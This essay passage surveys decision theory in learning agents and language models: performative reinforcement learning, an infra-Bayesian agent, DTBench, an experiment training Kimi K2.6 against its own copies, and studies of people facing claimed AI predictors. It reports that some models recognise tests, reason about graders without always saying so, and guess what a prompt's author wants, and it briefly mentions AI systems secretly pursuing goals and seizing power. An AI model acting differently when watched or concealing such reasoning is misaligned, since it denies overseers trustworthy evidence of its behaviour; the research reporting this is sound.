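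### Learning what a whole policy is worth

A learner could avoid the trouble with Newcomb's problem by estimating the value of policies instead of acts. It would then find that a policy of one-boxing earns 10 and a policy of two-boxing earns 5. Bell and colleagues cite earlier work in which such learners converge to the policy with the highest evidential expected value, but they say it is not yet clear how practical the approach is.

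Work on this has continued under the name "performative reinforcement learning". *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls a policy stable if it is the best policy for the environment it brings about, and optimal if it earns the most when its effect on the environment is also counted. In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing is stable and one-boxing is optimal. In the paper's own example, always taking one act is stable, but a policy that takes the other act a quarter of the time earns more.

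The usual method in this field is to train the best policy for the current environment, deploy it, let the environment change, and train again. Chen and Huang (2025) report in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* that all earlier algorithms aimed only at a stable policy. Their algorithm makes small changes to the policy and estimates how they affect the total reward after the environment has adjusted. In the Newcomb problem with small prizes, raising the probability of one-boxing from 0.50 to 0.51 raises the total reward from 7.50 to 7.55, so such a learner would keep raising that probability.

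Chen and Huang prove that their algorithm finds the best policy, assuming that the environment responds smoothly and the agent visits every situation often enough. The proof also assumes that the agent receives a bonus for acting randomly, and that this bonus is large compared with the environment's sensitivity to the policy. With that bonus, the agent would still sometimes take both boxes.

Many developers train language models with policy-gradient methods, which directly adjust the probabilities of an agent's acts. Bell and colleagues leave open how far their results extend to these methods. An ordinary policy-gradient method raises the probability of acts that earn more than the policy's average and treats the environment as fixed. Two-boxing earns 5 more reward at every value of p, so this method would also push an agent towards two-boxing. Basu, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Performative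 Policy Gradient*, present what they describe as the first policy-gradient algorithm to account for the environment's response to the policy.

All these methods depend on the predictor responding to each new version of the policy during training. If the predictor keeps using old logs, taking one box more often doesn't change what is in the opaque box, and the learner only loses the visible 5. A learner trained that way would take both boxes even if it estimated the value of whole policies.

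### Infra-Bayesian learners

An agent can also start with a model in which the environment responds to its policy. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, May 2026) reports experiments with such an agent. The agent is based on infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy and a collaborator introduced in 2020 for agents whose environment is too complicated for them to model fully.

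A Bayesian agent gives each hypothesis a probability and averages over them. An infra-Bayesian agent can leave some hypotheses without probabilities and judge each policy by the worst result that any of them allows. Aryal and colleagues' agent stores a finite set of evaluators. Each has a probability distribution μ over possible histories, a scale λ and an offset b, and it values a reward function f at

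λ × E[f] + b,

where the expectation uses μ. The value of a policy is the lowest figure that any evaluator gives. When an observation rules out some histories, the agent adds the value it had expected from them to b instead of discarding it, which keeps its later choices consistent with its original plan. To choose, it goes through a list of candidate policies, some of them random, and picks the one with the highest value. An evaluator can depend on the policy under consideration, so the agent can represent a predictor.

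In their version of Newcomb's problem, the visible box holds $1 and the opaque box $10 or nothing. If the agent takes one box with probability p and the predictor's accuracy is R, the predictor fills the box with probability

p × (2R − 1) + (1 − R).

The agent's average reward rises with p if R is above 0.55, which is also EDT's cutoff for taking one box with these prizes. At 90% accuracy, always taking one box earns $9 on average and always taking both earns $2. Aryal and colleagues ran the agent at predictor accuracies from 0.5 to 1 and averaged the results over 1,000 episodes. The agent consistently chose the best policy, taking both boxes below the cutoff and one box above it.

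The result shows less than the paper's abstract suggests. Aryal and colleagues gave the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn. They compared its rewards with the calculated optimum and discussed EDT and CDT without testing them. According to the abstract, the agent outperforms "classical decision theory agents", but they acknowledge that an agent following EDT would also take one box above the cutoff. They object that EDT does so for the wrong reason and can go wrong in similar cases, but they didn't test this. Since the agent knew the whole set-up, its caution about worst cases doesn't explain its success. It took one box because it compared whole policies using a model in which the prediction depended on the policy.

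The experiments compared the infra-Bayesian agent with Bayesian learners on bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly chooses between options with uncertain payoffs. In four such problems, the infra-Bayesian agent behaved identically to a Bayesian agent when it had a single evaluator containing the same hypotheses, as the theory implies it should.

In a harder test, one arm gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. The trap was that in "risky" worlds, the first arm also had some chance of a loss of 1,000. Each Bayesian agent started with a specific probability of being in a risky world, while the infra-Bayesian agent left that probability unspecified. The table shows results for agents that always picked the arm they currently valued most. Regret is how much less reward an agent received than one that knew which world it was in.

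| Worlds that are risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did much better than a Bayesian agent that was badly wrong about the danger, but no better than one that was right about it. In mostly safe worlds, its caution lost it a lot of reward.

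None of the bandit problems contained a predictor, so the experiments tested learning and prediction only separately. The current agent also handles only problems with a single situation and a small set of hypotheses, and Aryal and colleagues leave multi-step decisions to future work.

### Environments that keep a copy of the agent

Testing an agent that has to learn about a predictor requires an environment that predicts the agent. Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021), in *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, build such environments by giving the environment's program the code that creates the agent. The program makes a copy of the agent, trains it alongside the original, and checks what the copy would do in situations that the original may never encounter. They note that these environments include Newcomblike decision processes as a special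 case.

In one of their environments, the agent enters a series of rooms, a quarter of which contain a button. In those rooms it gets +1 for pushing the button and −1 for not pushing. In the others its act makes no difference. Instead, the environment runs the copy as if there were a button, and gives the agent −1 if the copy pushes it and +1 if it doesn't. An agent that pushes every button therefore averages −0.5 per room, and one that never pushes averages +0.5.

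An agent that can see a button always gains 2 by pushing it, so value-based learning leads to pushing, much as it leads to taking both boxes. Alexander and colleagues ran four standard learning algorithms for 100,000 steps each. The value-based algorithms Q-learning and DQN averaged −0.45 and −0.47, and the policy-gradient algorithms A2C and PPO averaged −0.50 and −0.24. All four would have done better by never pushing a button.

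The method Alexander and colleagues propose works only if the copy does what the original would do, so two instances with the same training must act identically within a run. To achieve this, they suggest having both instances read from the same list of random numbers, generated in advance.

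## Language models faced with predictors and copies

Unlike the learners that Bell and colleagues studied, a language model will state an opinion about decision theory if asked, because its training text includes decades of argument about Newcomb's problem. That opinion may not match its behavior. A model could call FDT the correct theory, defect when a prompt describes a prisoner's dilemma against its copy, and do something else when it schedules operations for managers who really have run a copy of it. A predictor needs to know how the model acts in real situations like the last one, but most of the evidence so far concerns stated opinions and choices in hypothetical scenarios.

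### What DTBench measures

A team at Redwood Research created DTBench (Decision Theory Benchmark) to test how well models reason about Newcomb-like problems. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, describes it as 537 handcrafted multiple-choice questions. Oesterheld wrote most of them. The benchmark includes 407 capability questions, which have correct answers. For example, a question might ask which option CDT recommends in a story about a predictor, which someone can answer even if they reject CDT. The other 130 questions are about attitudes, such as whether the model recommends one-boxing, and have no correct answers.

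Random guessing would get 40% of the capability questions right. The benchmark's creators think the highest achievable score is at or close to 100%, because a second expert checked every answer. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 gets 98% right, which leaves about eight wrong answers. The capability questions therefore no longer distinguish well between the best models.

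A high score shows that a model can work out what each theory recommends, but it doesn't show which theory the model would follow. Epoch AI leaves the attitude questions out of its accuracy chart and keeps the share of answers that agree with EDT in a separate data file.

That share needs careful reading, because a model can give the CDT answer to some questions without accepting CDT. Cooper, who checked the benchmark's answers, looked at the attitude questions on which an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.7, had not fully agreed with EDT, and found sixteen that were "confounded" in this way. In one, an AI assistant notices that its user's program will train an agent to behave more as CDT recommends than as EDT does, and the model must say whether the assistant has to warn her. Opus 4.7 answered "no" all four times, which counts as the CDT answer. But someone who accepts EDT could also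 answer "no", perhaps because the user may want such an agent.

Cooper found 17 other questions on which Opus 4.7 had not fully agreed with EDT. Cooper thinks EDT and FDT give the same answer to 13 of these, so preferring FDT would not explain the model's departures from EDT there. On two others, ordinary EDT gives a different answer from both FDT and updateless EDT. A model that consistently followed FDT would look less evidential on those two questions, but no closer to CDT.

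### A preference for EDT, or trouble with CDT

A University of Latvia thesis, *Lielo valodas modeļu lēmumu teorētiskā uzvedība Ņūkomba tipa problēmās* ("The decision-theoretic behaviour of large language models in Newcomb-type problems"), reports that language models lean strongly towards EDT. It tested 15 leading models on 64 problems, using an algorithm to vary the problem type, the story, the payoffs and the acts that EDT and CDT recommend. The models gave 5,760 responses, an average of six per model per problem, and their support for EDT averaged 84%, far more than chance could explain.

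The same models answered 93.8% of the questions about EDT correctly, but only 48.7% of those about CDT. This makes their preference for EDT hard to interpret. A model that always worked out what EDT recommends, even when the question was about CDT, would get all the EDT questions right, but the CDT questions only where the two theories agree. If they agreed in half of the problems, it would score 50% on CDT, close to the 48.7% reported in the thesis. It would also appear to prefer EDT, although it had never weighed EDT against CDT.

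The thesis therefore shows that these models' answers lean towards EDT on problems of this form, but not that the models would still prefer EDT if they understood CDT. If misunderstanding were the whole explanation, this tendency should weaken as models improve. But *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas*, a research note from August 2026, reports that stronger models have so far been less favourable to CDT.

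Several people have also asked chatbots about Newcomb's problem. In *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing* (June 2025), the blogger jacktlab found that every model he tried favoured one-boxing. Some gave reasons that sounded like FDT, and others said that they preferred EDT. He warned that a model's stated reasons may not be its actual reasons, and that a different phrasing might change the answers. A comment on the post gives an example of unstable answers, in which DeepSeek R1 first said that a priori knowledge exists and then denied it when asked again.

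Polls like this are weak evidence, especially when they use the original prizes. A model's training data may include many statements that one-boxers leave with $1,000,000, and the model may be repeating that familiar answer. A better test would put $1,001 in the opaque box. With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, one-boxing would be worth about $991 under EDT and two-boxing about $1,010, so a model that still recommended one box would not be following EDT.

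### Training Kimi K2.6 against its own copies

The August 2026 experiment tested whether training can change what a model says about decision theory. Oesterheld and colleagues had asked in 2024 whether a language model rewarded in Newcomb-like environments would come to favour CDT in general, including on abstract questions. The experimenters used Kimi K2.6, a language model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They wrote 32 prompts, each describing a one-shot prisoner's dilemma against another instance with the same weights and prompt. Half of the prompts used the following payoffs, with the model's own points first.

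| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| Defect | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

Cooperating here means giving up one point so that the copy gains two. In the other 16 prompts, defecting against a cooperator earned 10 points instead of 2.

The stories varied widely. In one, two stallholders at a fair each decide whether to hold or slash their price. In another, each instance writes a haiku, and mentioning a river counts as cooperating. Kimi reliably recognised the game even though none of the prompts contained words such as "prisoner", "defect" or "twin". Four prompts, about races and a climb, also stressed that the model's choice had no direct effect on the copy's and that the two might differ.

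At each step of training, Kimi produced 16 runs for each prompt, or 512 in all. The experimenters scored each run by the average number of points its choice would earn against the choices of the other 15 runs for the same prompt. They reinforced each run by the difference between its score and the average score of the 16 runs, so a run that scored above average became more likely, along with the reasoning that led to its choice. They stopped after 70 steps, when the results had settled.

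### Why comparing runs within a group rewards defection

Suppose that 12 of the 16 runs cooperate and 4 defect, with the payoffs in the table. A cooperator faces 11 other cooperators and 4 defectors, so its score is

(11 × 1 + 4 × (−1)) / 15 = 0.47.

A defector faces 12 cooperators and 3 other defectors, so its score is

(12 × 2 + 3 × 0) / 15 = 1.6.

The group's average is 0.75, so training makes the defectors' reasoning more likely and the cooperators' less likely. The same calculation gives the results for other groups.

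| Cooperators among the 16 runs | Cooperator's score | Defector's score | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | – | 1 |
| 12 | 0.47 | 1.6 | 0.75 |
| 8 | −0.07 | 1.07 | 0.5 |
| 4 | −0.6 | 0.53 | 0.25 |
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |

In every mixed group, a defector scores 1.13 points more than a cooperator. The group average falls as defection spreads, but this doesn't affect training because the experimenters compared each run only with others in its own group. By the end, defectors earn nothing, while members of a fully cooperative group would have earned 1 point each.

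If all 16 runs cooperated, each would get the average score, so training would change nothing. A model that never defected could therefore keep cooperating, like a learner that never tries taking both boxes. But some of Kimi's runs defected while others cooperated, and whenever that happened, training favoured the defectors.

Scoring each run against the whole group made the pressure to defect steadier. If each run were scored against a single partner instead, the two cooperators in a group of four might happen to play each other, leaving the two defectors to play each other. The cooperators would then earn 1 point each and the defectors nothing, so training would reinforce cooperation that time. The experimenters expect such choices of method to affect only the speed and stability of learning.

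The note quotes Kimi's reasoning about the two market stalls at three points in training. At step 1, Kimi first reasoned that slashing its price was better whatever the other vendor did, but then noticed that an identical vendor would reach the same conclusion, and held its price. It held its price again at step 35. At step 70, it still noted that the vendors would reason identically, but concluded that both would slash their prices, and slashed its own.

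### What changed after training

The experimenters asked Kimi 1,000 times which decision theory it thought was correct. It named CDT 3.4 times as often after training as before. Otherwise it mostly named FDT or similar theories, not EDT. Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each named FDT in all 100 runs.

After Kimi learned in training to defect against its copies, 24 of its answers to DTBench's 130 attitude questions moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT. Two moved the other way, and one moved from neither theory to CDT. The net shift was about 32% of the answers that had agreed only with EDT, so there were roughly 70 of these before training. Kimi still agreed only with EDT on more than a third of the attitude questions after training.

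Only 3 of the 24 answers were about prisoner's dilemmas against copies, the kind of game in the training prompts. Seven involved a predictor, 8 involved several parties, 3 involved a stag hunt (a game in which cooperating pays only if the other side cooperates too) and 3 were abstract, so the effect had spread beyond the kind of game used in training. After training, Kimi still answered just under 90% of the capability questions correctly, so training hadn't simply made it unable to identify what EDT recommends.

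A single answer is weak evidence, as one of the attitude questions shows. The question mentions a 2013 survey of LessWrong, an internet forum with a long-standing interest in decision theory, in which one-boxing was about nine times as popular as two-boxing. It then asks whether the model agrees more with EDT or with CDT. Kimi chose CDT in 11.8% of about 1,000 runs before training and in 25.4% of about 1,000 runs afterwards, so its recorded answer could have changed or stayed the same by chance. But chance should move roughly as many answers towards EDT as towards CDT, and the actual split was very uneven, at 24 to 2.

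Kimi's stated views also depended on how the experimenters phrased the question. Before training, it never agreed in 20 runs that cooperating in a twin prisoner's dilemma is irrational, but after training it agreed in 18 of 20. When they asked instead whether LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in the same game, it said no all 20 times, both before and after training. Its written reasoning shows that mentioning the forum led it to accept the forum's case for cooperating. Relying on either question alone would have given a misleading impression of how far training had changed its views.

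In an earlier trial run, Kimi also described LessWrong's users as "wannabe rationalists" while arguing for CDT. The experimenters checked whether training had made it hostile to the forum in general and concluded that it probably hadn't. Untrained Kimi sometimes made similar remarks when it argued for CDT, and it was more likely than the trained model to call the forum's users systematically overconfident.

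The experimenters claim only to have shown that the effect is possible. They simplified the games and chose a design to make the effect easy to observe. They think it very unlikely that developers would train a commercial model on games that mirror the twin prisoner's dilemma so closely. In more ordinary training with several agents, the pressure towards CDT might be much weaker and noisier, although there could be far more of that training. Developers might also be able to override the effect by training for the attitudes they want. The note gives no estimate of how large the effect would be in a commercial model.

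It also isn't obvious which attitudes developers should want. The note suggests that following CDT might make some ways of seizing power harder for AI systems that secretly pursue their own goals. But CDT agents may be more likely to fight over resources inside a company, and may miss forms of cooperation that could help avoid the worst outcomes.

### Whether defecting is a sign of CDT

Defecting against a copy of itself doesn't show that a model follows causal decision theory, because evidential decision theory can also recommend defecting. Two instances with the same weights and prompt have the same probability of cooperating, but they can still choose differently because their outputs are sampled randomly. An instance's choice is evidence about that shared probability, and it is strong evidence only if the instance was very unsure of the probability beforehand.

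With the payoffs in the table, an instance gains two points if its copy cooperates and one point by defecting itself. EDT therefore recommends cooperating if the probability that the copy will make the same choice is above 75%, the same cutoff as in a Newcomb problem with $1 in the visible box and $2 in the opaque one. The experimenters work out four cases in which the instance initially thinks it is equally likely to cooperate or defect.

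| What the instance believes about its probability of cooperating | Chance that the copy makes the same choice | EDT recommends |
|---|---|---|
| It is either 0 or 1 | 100% | Cooperating |
| It is probably near 0 or near 1 (a "Jeffreys prior") | 75% | Either |
| Every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely | 67% | Defecting |
| It is exactly one half | 50% | Defecting |

In the prompts where defecting could earn 10 points, the copy would have to match the instance's choice more than 92% of the time. A model can't necessarily tell by introspection which row applies to it, just as people may not know how often they play paper in rock-paper-scissors. If someone had tested its weights many times and told the model the result, it would know the probability, as in the last row.

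Policy-based theories may recommend some defection too. Suppose each instance cooperates with probability p, and their random choices are independent. With the payoffs in the table, they average p points, so always cooperating is best. When defecting can earn 10, they average

p² + 9 × p × (1 − p) = 9p − 8p²,

which is highest when p is 9/16. Instances that cooperated about 56% of the time would average 2.53 points, while instances that always cooperated would get 1. In half of the prompts, therefore, the best policy for a model that could randomise would include a good deal of defection.

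One reader of the note, who generally prefers FDT, thought that FDT and similar theories probably ought to recommend defection in this setting, possibly because training reinforced each run according to how far its points were above or below its group's average. These differences always add up to zero, so the runs can't all gain by cooperating, but a lone defector does gain. An agent that cared about reinforcement instead of points would have no reason to favour a policy of cooperation.

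The reader still found the shift towards CDT unsurprising, because CDT gives the simpler argument for defecting and people generally associate CDT with defection. Training may therefore have strengthened that association more than it taught Kimi to reason causally. To test this, one could train the model on the same games against an unrelated opponent, where EDT, CDT and FDT would all normally recommend defecting. If its answers moved just as far towards CDT, the copies would not explain the shift.

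To prevent the shift, the experimenters suggest teaching the model to pick the policy it would want every instance in its position to follow, and then to follow it. With the payoffs in the table, the model would always cooperate, so there would be no defecting runs to reinforce. But if defecting against a cooperator earned 4 points, the best policy would be to cooperate 75% of the time. If the model couldn't randomise reliably, training would again reinforce its defecting runs until it always defected. An outside source of random numbers might help, because the model's runs could then differ in the number they received instead of in their reasoning.

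Another option is to tell the model during training to reason as CDT recommends. It might then learn to associate this reasoning with the instruction and stop reasoning that way when the instruction is removed. The experimenters warn that the instruction could backfire by producing more causal reasoning for training to reinforce.

### When someone really predicts the model

Kimi's games were more realistic than a question about Newcomb's problem in that the other runs existed and their choices affected Kimi's score. But the prompts described one copy, while the experimenters scored Kimi against 15 other runs. Nobody predicted Kimi's choice and acted on the prediction before it chose. The experiment therefore shows how training changed Kimi's choices in games described in a prompt, and what it said about decision theory afterwards.

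A model may also treat such a prompt as a puzzle with an expected answer. In the market-stall example at step 1, one of Kimi's reasons for holding its price was that many similar prompts are designed to elicit cooperation with a copy. At step 35, it considered whether the prompt was testing for that kind of reasoning. It chose partly by guessing what the prompt's author wanted, which an agent selling real goods for a stallholder would have no reason to do.

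Other models show signs of the same problem. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same weights, reports significant rates of awareness of being tested and of reasoning about being graded. The model didn't always mention either in its written reasoning, so reading that reasoning can't rule them out. Anthropic also found less awareness of graders in deployment settings, so a model may act differently in real use than it did in a test. The model's answers about itself repeatedly included requests that Anthropic check them against evidence of its internal states instead of simply accepting them.

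In real use, a model would also have to recognise that it faced this kind of problem. Kimi was given all four payoffs and told that the other player had the same weights. The hospital's scheduling agent would see a timetable with two operations in one room. Unless it knew that the managers had already run a copy of it, it might report the error or hide it without considering what its choice was evidence of. The managers could then infer very little about what it would do from its preferred decision theory.

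A direct test would need a predictor that does what the prompt describes. For example, an experimenter could ask a model to increase the balance of a real account, run copies of the model on the same input, and fill the opaque box according to their choices. She could then compare the model's choice with its choice in an imaginary version of the game, and with its stated preference among decision theories. The test would also need cases where the prompt gives the model enough information to infer that someone has predicted its choice, but doesn't mention Newcomb's problem or list the payoffs.

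## People who are told that an AI system has predicted them

Naito and Shirado (2026), in *AI prediction leads people to forgo guaranteed rewards*, tested what people do when they believe an AI system has already predicted their choice. They ran four online studies with 1,305 participants and registered their plans before collecting data. Three of the studies used a small version of Newcomb's problem with real money. Box A held $1. Box B held $3 if the AI had predicted that the participant would take only box B, and nothing if it had predicted that she would take both.

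Participants read that the AI had already made its prediction and that nothing could now change what was in box B, but they read nothing about the AI's accuracy. No AI system actually predicted their choices. In the first study, the software put $3 in every box B, so one-boxers left with $3 and two-boxers with $4.

### An AI predictor and a random device

In the first study, half of the 200 participants saw a picture of a robot whose eyes followed their cursor, and the other half saw a wheel that would fill box B at random. In the second study, with 601 participants, one group chatted with a bot built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 about the last expensive thing they had bought and their attitude to luck. After eight exchanges, the bot claimed to know what they would do next. Another group only read that an AI system had predicted them. Two more groups faced a random generator, one of them after ten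 trial draws.

| Study | What determined the large prize | Share who one-boxed |
|---|---|---|
| First | Random wheel | 26.0% |
| First | AI | 41.0% |
| Second | Random generator, with or without trial draws | 15.3% |
| Second | AI, no chat | 45.0% |
| Second | AI, after a chat | 42.0% |
| Third (imagined situations) | No prediction | 10.6% |
| Third (imagined situations) | AI | 26.7% |
| Third (imagined situations) | Human expert | 36.6% |

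The chat made no significant difference, so mentioning an AI seems to have been enough. Some people took one box even when a random device had filled it, which neither EDT nor CDT recommends. Compared with that baseline, the supposed prediction raised the share of people who took one box by about 15 percentage points in the first study and 28 in the second.

Naito and Shirado calculate that one-boxing lowered earnings in the AI groups by between 10.7% and 42.9%. About 43% of these participants took one box, and each gave up $1, which was a quarter of the $4 available if box B was always full and all of the money available if it was always empty. They treat the prediction as fixed, as a causal theorist would. If a real AI had been right 90% of the time, one-boxers would have averaged $2.70 and two-boxers $1.30.

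In the third study, 303 people answered questions about three imagined situations. In one, a job seeker has finished her interviews with a company that makes offers only to candidates it expects won't interview elsewhere. The company has already decided whether to make her an offer when a rival invites her to an interview. Declining the invitation corresponds to one-boxing. The other two situations involved a free data coupon from a phone company and a choice of tasks on a freelancing website.

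More people one-boxed when the predictor was a human expert than when it was an AI, but this doesn't necessarily mean they thought the human was more accurate. One participant wrote that they wouldn't want to work for a company that used an AI in this way. Someone who feels like that has less to lose if the offer never comes, so they have a reason to accept the rival's invitation however accurate the AI is. Another participant wrote that the AI would screen them out if they tried to apply for both tasks, although in the story it had already finished. CDT would also recommend one-boxing to someone with that mistaken belief.

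### Whether participants reasoned evidentially

With prizes of $1 and $3, one-boxing has the higher expected value under EDT only if the predictor is right more than two-thirds of the time. In the second study, participants estimated the AI's accuracy after choosing but before seeing the result. They imagined playing 100 times, starting fresh each time, and said how often the AI would predict the choice they had just made. The average was 62.1% without the chat and 62.9% with it, compared with about 50% for the random generator. At 62%, EDT values one-boxing at

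0.62 × $3 = $1.86

and two-boxing at

$1 + 0.38 × $3 = $2.14.

A person with the average belief should therefore have taken both boxes under EDT as well as CDT.

Naito and Shirado found no significant difference between the estimates of one-boxers and two-boxers in either AI group. This suggests that the 62% average does not hide a group of people who took one box because their own estimates were high. If half the participants had said 50% and the other half 74%, the average would still be 62%, but the second half would have had a good evidential reason to take one box, and one-boxers would then have given higher estimates than two-boxers.

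This doesn't rule out evidential reasoning, because with these prizes EDT recommends one-boxing if the accuracies for one-boxers and two-boxers add up to more than 4/3. A one-boxer who said 62% would meet this cutoff if she thought the AI was right about two-boxers more than 71% of the time, but nobody asked her about that. The cutoff also wouldn't apply to a participant who cared only about winning at least $3. She would have a 62% chance with one box and a 38% chance with two, so EDT would recommend taking one.

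Naito and Shirado's own explanation, "predictive binding", combines two beliefs. The participant believes that the AI has predicted what she expects herself to do ("perceived predictiveness"), and that she will act as she expects ("internal coherence"). Together, these beliefs make her choice seem tied to the contents of the box.

Internal coherence could explain why people with similar beliefs about the AI chose differently, but it can't by itself make one-boxing worthwhile. Even someone who was certain to do what she expected would think the prediction matched her choice only 62% of the time.

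Their statistical model fills this gap by assuming that people choose imprecisely, picking an option less often the worse it looks. If p is the AI's perceived accuracy, an evidential calculation gives one-boxing an advantage of 6p − 4 dollars, while a causal calculation always gives −$1. When p is 62%, the evidential figure is only −$0.28, so someone who calculated this way and chose imprecisely might take one box a little less than half the time, which is roughly how often people did.

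The best-fitting model mixed the two calculations, giving the evidential one an estimated weight of 0.68 in the AI groups and 0.44 in the random groups. Naito and Shirado estimate an 82.6% probability that the true weight was higher in the AI groups, which they don't consider decisive. The comparison is weak partly because both calculations give −$1 when p is one half. The choices of people who thought the random generator matched them half the time are therefore almost no evidence of which calculation they used.

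Some of the participants' explanations don't fit either theory. Naito and Shirado quote six one-boxers from the second study. One reasoned evidentially, writing that committing to box B was the only way to get the most from a highly accurate AI. But three said they had tried to do the opposite of what the AI would predict. They expected it to predict that they would take both boxes. If it did, box B would be empty, and taking it alone would earn nothing. These participants had either misunderstood the rules or cared more about proving the prediction wrong than about the money.

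### Earlier experiments with invented predictors

The psychologists Shafir and Tversky had also tested people with a predictor that didn't exist, in *Thinking through uncertainty* (1992). According to *When to take one box, when to take two*, 40 participants first answered several dozen questions about prisoner's dilemmas. They then read that a new program from MIT had analysed their answers and predicted their last choice. Box A held 20 points, and box B held 250 or nothing. The program had supposedly been right about 92% of one-boxers and 83% of two-boxers, so under EDT one-boxing was worth 230 points and two-boxing 62.5. Sixty-five percent of the participants took one box.

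Shafir and Tversky attributed this to a failure to think through each possibility separately. In the prisoner's dilemma, many people defect when they know the other player's move, whichever it is, but cooperate when they don't know it. Shafir and Tversky discussed this as "quasi-magical thinking", in which people act as though they could influence an outcome without believing that they can. But the pattern is also consistent with EDT. If a player's choice is good evidence of what the other player did, EDT can recommend that she cooperate when she doesn't know the other player's move and defect when she does.

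Ahmed denied that the experiment posed a genuine Newcomb problem. He suspected that participants thought the program worked by detecting what caused their initial inclinations. If they did, the tickle defence would apply, and EDT would recommend taking both boxes. Neal agrees with that inference but sees little reason to think participants believed the program worked that way. He has other doubts, because the stakes were only about a dollar, participants spent little time deliberating, and they may not have had good reason to think the claimed accuracy applied to them.

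Most of these doubts also apply to Naito and Shirado's studies. Their participants played for small sums too, and they had no evidence about the AI's accuracy, whereas Neal requires the chooser to have good grounds for knowing how accurate the predictor is.

A real program might have predicted participants' choices fairly well in the 1992 experiment. Shafir and Tversky found afterwards that a simple rule based on participants' earlier answers would have correctly classified 70% of one-boxers and 71% of two-boxers. With the prizes in that experiment, EDT recommends one-boxing if the predictor's accuracy is above 54%. Neal warns that the rule would probably do worse with new people, because Shafir and Tversky chose it using the same 40 participants.

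Small changes in how an experimenter presents the problem can matter more than the predictor's accuracy. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* reports two experiments about an imaginary game show. The host offers the contestant $1,000, and a machine has already put $1 million in her bank account if it predicted she would refuse. The machine has made two million predictions without error. In the first experiment, 84 of 99 people refused the $1,000, which corresponds to one-boxing. In the second, 31 of 92 did.

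The second experiment added a sentence saying that the machine had collected information about contestants before the show, and comprehension questions about what happens when the machine is wrong. The paper suggests that people tacitly treat a very strong correlation as a causal connection, and that these questions interrupt the habit. But the two experiments recruited people through different websites, and in each about 70% of recruits failed the checks and were excluded from the analysis, so any difference between the results could have other causes.

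| Experiment | Accuracy that participants read or estimated | EDT's cutoff | Share who one-boxed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shafir and Tversky | 92% for one-boxers, 83% for two-boxers | 54% | 65% |
| Game show, first version | No errors in two million | 50.05% | 85% |
| Game show, second version | No errors in two million | 50.05% | 34% |
| Naito and Shirado, second study, AI groups | About 62% on average | 67% | 42–45% |

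If people one-box because they tacitly assume that their choice affects the prediction, they are applying causal reasoning to a mistaken belief. Two-boxing does not show that someone reasons as causal theorists do, either. Causal theorists usually think that taking both boxes is right, but say they would be glad to learn they had taken only one, since they would then probably be rich. But in the second game-show experiment, 56 of the 61 two-boxers said they would rather learn they had taken the $1,000.

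### Predictions that change what people do

In Naito and Shirado's fourth study, 201 people played five rounds and saw the prediction and the result after each. The AI always predicted one-boxing for one group and two-boxing for the other, but participants didn't know this. Since the prediction never varied within a group, two-boxing earned $1 more than one-boxing in every round.

In the group with two-boxing predictions, the share of people who took one box fell from about 52% in the first round to 31% in the last. The accuracy of the predictions therefore rose from 48.5% to 69.3%, although the system had learned nothing. The sociologist Robert Merton wrote about such self-fulfilling prophecies in 1948. In the other group, the share of one-boxers didn't change significantly.

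Naito and Shirado see this as further evidence of predictive binding, but simple learning could produce the same result. People who found box B empty had a good reason to take the sure $1 next time, since EDT and CDT both recommend that to anyone who expects the box to be empty again. In the other group, one-boxers got $3 and two-boxers got $4, so nobody had a bad result to prompt a change. Separating the two explanations would require a comparison group whose box B was also empty every time, but for a reason unrelated to prediction.

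In the last round, 31% of participants still took one box, about twice the share who had done so with the random generator in the second study. Some of them may have continued to trust the AI despite its mistakes. But one-boxing was common from the start, when participants estimated the AI's accuracy at about 58% on average, which was further below the two-thirds cutoff than the average estimate in the second study.

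A real predictor would have to allow for the effect of its own announcement. If it forecast the choices of people facing an AI from those of people facing the random generator, it would predict that about 15% take one box, but over 40% do. Neal points out that the announced accuracy can also affect people's choices. Suppose a predictor tells people that it is right 70% of the time, and their response lowers its accuracy to 65%. If it then announces 65%, its accuracy might fall to 60%, and so on down to chance. Neal expects that there is usually some figure above EDT's cutoff that remains true once people have heard it, but says that only experiments could establish this.

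People may also resist a forecast they can see. In *Do Personalized AI Predictions Change Subsequent Decision-Outcomes?*, Gorny, Groos and Strobel (2024) trained a real predictor on about 15,700 earlier choices in the dictator game, in which one person decides how much of a sum of money to give to another. The system used a participant's demographic details to predict whether she would give at most a quarter, between a quarter and a half, or more than half. Showing people this forecast didn't significantly push them outside the predicted range, though they tended to give less within it. Those who generally dislike threats to their freedom did move out of the range by giving less. Gorny and colleagues call a forecast that loses accuracy in this way a "self-defying prophecy". Their participants weren't in Newcomb's problem, because they saw the forecast before choosing and their payoffs didn't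 depend on it.

### Claims of prediction between people and machines

A company may be able to influence people just by saying that an AI has predicted them. Without building a predictor, the freelancing website in the third study might persuade some workers to apply for only one task. The shop owner in the trust game had to pay to simulate the agent, but making this claim costs almost nothing. If the claim is false, a worker's choice is no evidence about which tasks she will get, and EDT and CDT both recommend applying for everything. A worker who follows EDT therefore needs to know whether the predictor exists and how often it is right about each choice. Naito and Shirado's participants formed their own beliefs about both.

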